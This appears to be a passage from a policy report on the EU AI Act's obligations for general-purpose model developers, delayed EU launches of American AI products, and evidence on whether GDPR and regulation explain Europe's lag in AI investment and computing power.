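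The postponement therefore did not affect the rules for models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

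Europe's rules classify models mainly by the computing power used to train them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives thresholds of 10²³ training operations for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for systemic risk. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10²⁵, exceed the higher threshold. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. This spares most European start-ups that build on open-weight models from those duties.

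None of these duties resembles China's political review of chatbots. A European developer must write documents and manage risks, but can release a general-purpose model without waiting for approval. Two parts of the law come close to content control. The ban on sexual images restricts what a system may produce, and developers must address the risk of "harmful manipulation", which a regulator could interpret broadly. So far the Commission has not used the manipulation provision to judge political opinions.

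Enforcement has only just begun. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concerned safety. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. The duty to publish one was already a year old, so it can hardly have burdened those companies much. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That would be closer to what Washington did to Anthropic.

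### Models and features that came late to Europe

Several American products reached the EU late or not at all, and the laws involved were mostly older than the AI Act or separate from it.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | None named |
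| Llama 3.2 models that read images (Meta) | September 2024 | Withheld | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition |

Google postponed Bard in the EU after Ireland's data-protection regulator said the company had not explained how it would protect Europeans' privacy. Britain, whose data-protection law was almost identical, got Bard on the same day as the United States. The wording of the law therefore cannot fully explain the delay, and the regulator's attitude must have mattered too.

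Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold upcoming models from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its complaint was about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. A month earlier, the Irish regulator had asked Meta to pause a plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still released its text-only models in the EU.

Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to rivals. The release pattern supports this explanation. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on Macs from October 2024, and the EU had designated the iPhone's operating system under the act but not the Mac's.

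All four cases began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for models started to apply, so the Act could have affected them only through companies' preparations for it. The companies were also lobbying against regulation, which gave them a motive to blame it. Bonabi and colleagues date Claude's delayed arrival in Europe but give no reason for the delay, and its maker, then a young company, may simply have launched in its largest markets first.

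These delays kept European consumers waiting for some months. Only Meta's decision could have directly held back European model builders, because it denied them weights to build on, but they could use other open-weight models. The late arrival of an American chatbot may even have given European rivals some time with less competition.

### The GDPR and technology investment

The better evidence that European rules reduce innovation concerns the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after that date. After the GDPR took effect, European firms signed 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week relative to American firms, and the average deal raised 39.6 per cent less money. Together, these figures imply that total investment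 was about half what it would otherwise have been (0.824 × 0.604 = 0.50).

That estimate probably overstates the lasting effect. The study covers only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. It also assumes that European and American investment would otherwise have moved together, so any American boom in 2018 would look like damage to Europe.

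Two later studies find other kinds of harm. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that after the GDPR about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused data, which the law was meant to prevent. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud company and found that European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than comparable American firms after the GDPR. This study is the closest of the three to AI, though the firms were ordinary users of cloud services, not model developers.

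### Does regulation explain Europe's distance from the frontier?

Many Europeans think their own rules are holding the continent back. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates, above all in its demands on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment only postponed the problem. Her complaint is serious for companies that want to sell recruitment or medical software, but much less relevant to frontier models, which fall under different duties. The high-risk rules she criticises had also not begun to apply by December 2026.

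The timing also counts against the AI Act as the main cause. The United States had produced every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023, before the Act's duties for models began in August 2025. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, gave companies little reason to hold back in anticipation because it barely dealt with general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for those models after ChatGPT's release had made OpenAI's lead clear.

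The GDPR is old enough to have slowed Europe's AI, but its measured effect is small compared with the gap in capital between Europe and the United States. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, put the EU's share of the world's venture capital funds at 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States. Even if the GDPR had halved Europe's share and repealing it restored the loss, the United States would still have about five times as much.

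Computing power is just as lopsided. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that the United States had 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify and China had 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for the rest of the world, including Europe. Their list covers only a minority of all such machines, but the missing ones are unlikely to reverse a gap that large.

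Europe also has no large technology company like Microsoft or Alibaba that can pay for frontier training with profits from its other businesses. Its home market of about 450 million people is divided by language and national law, and American services compete in it freely. Chinese developers had a protected market of 1.4 billion people, and they came much closer to the frontier than Europeans did, under content rules far heavier than anything in the AI Act.

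Regulation could still affect where companies settle. Draghi reports that close to 30 per cent of the European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a billion-dollar valuation moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Some may have left to escape European rules, but more than half of that period came before the GDPR took effect, and companies that need a lot of money have reason to move closer to investors.
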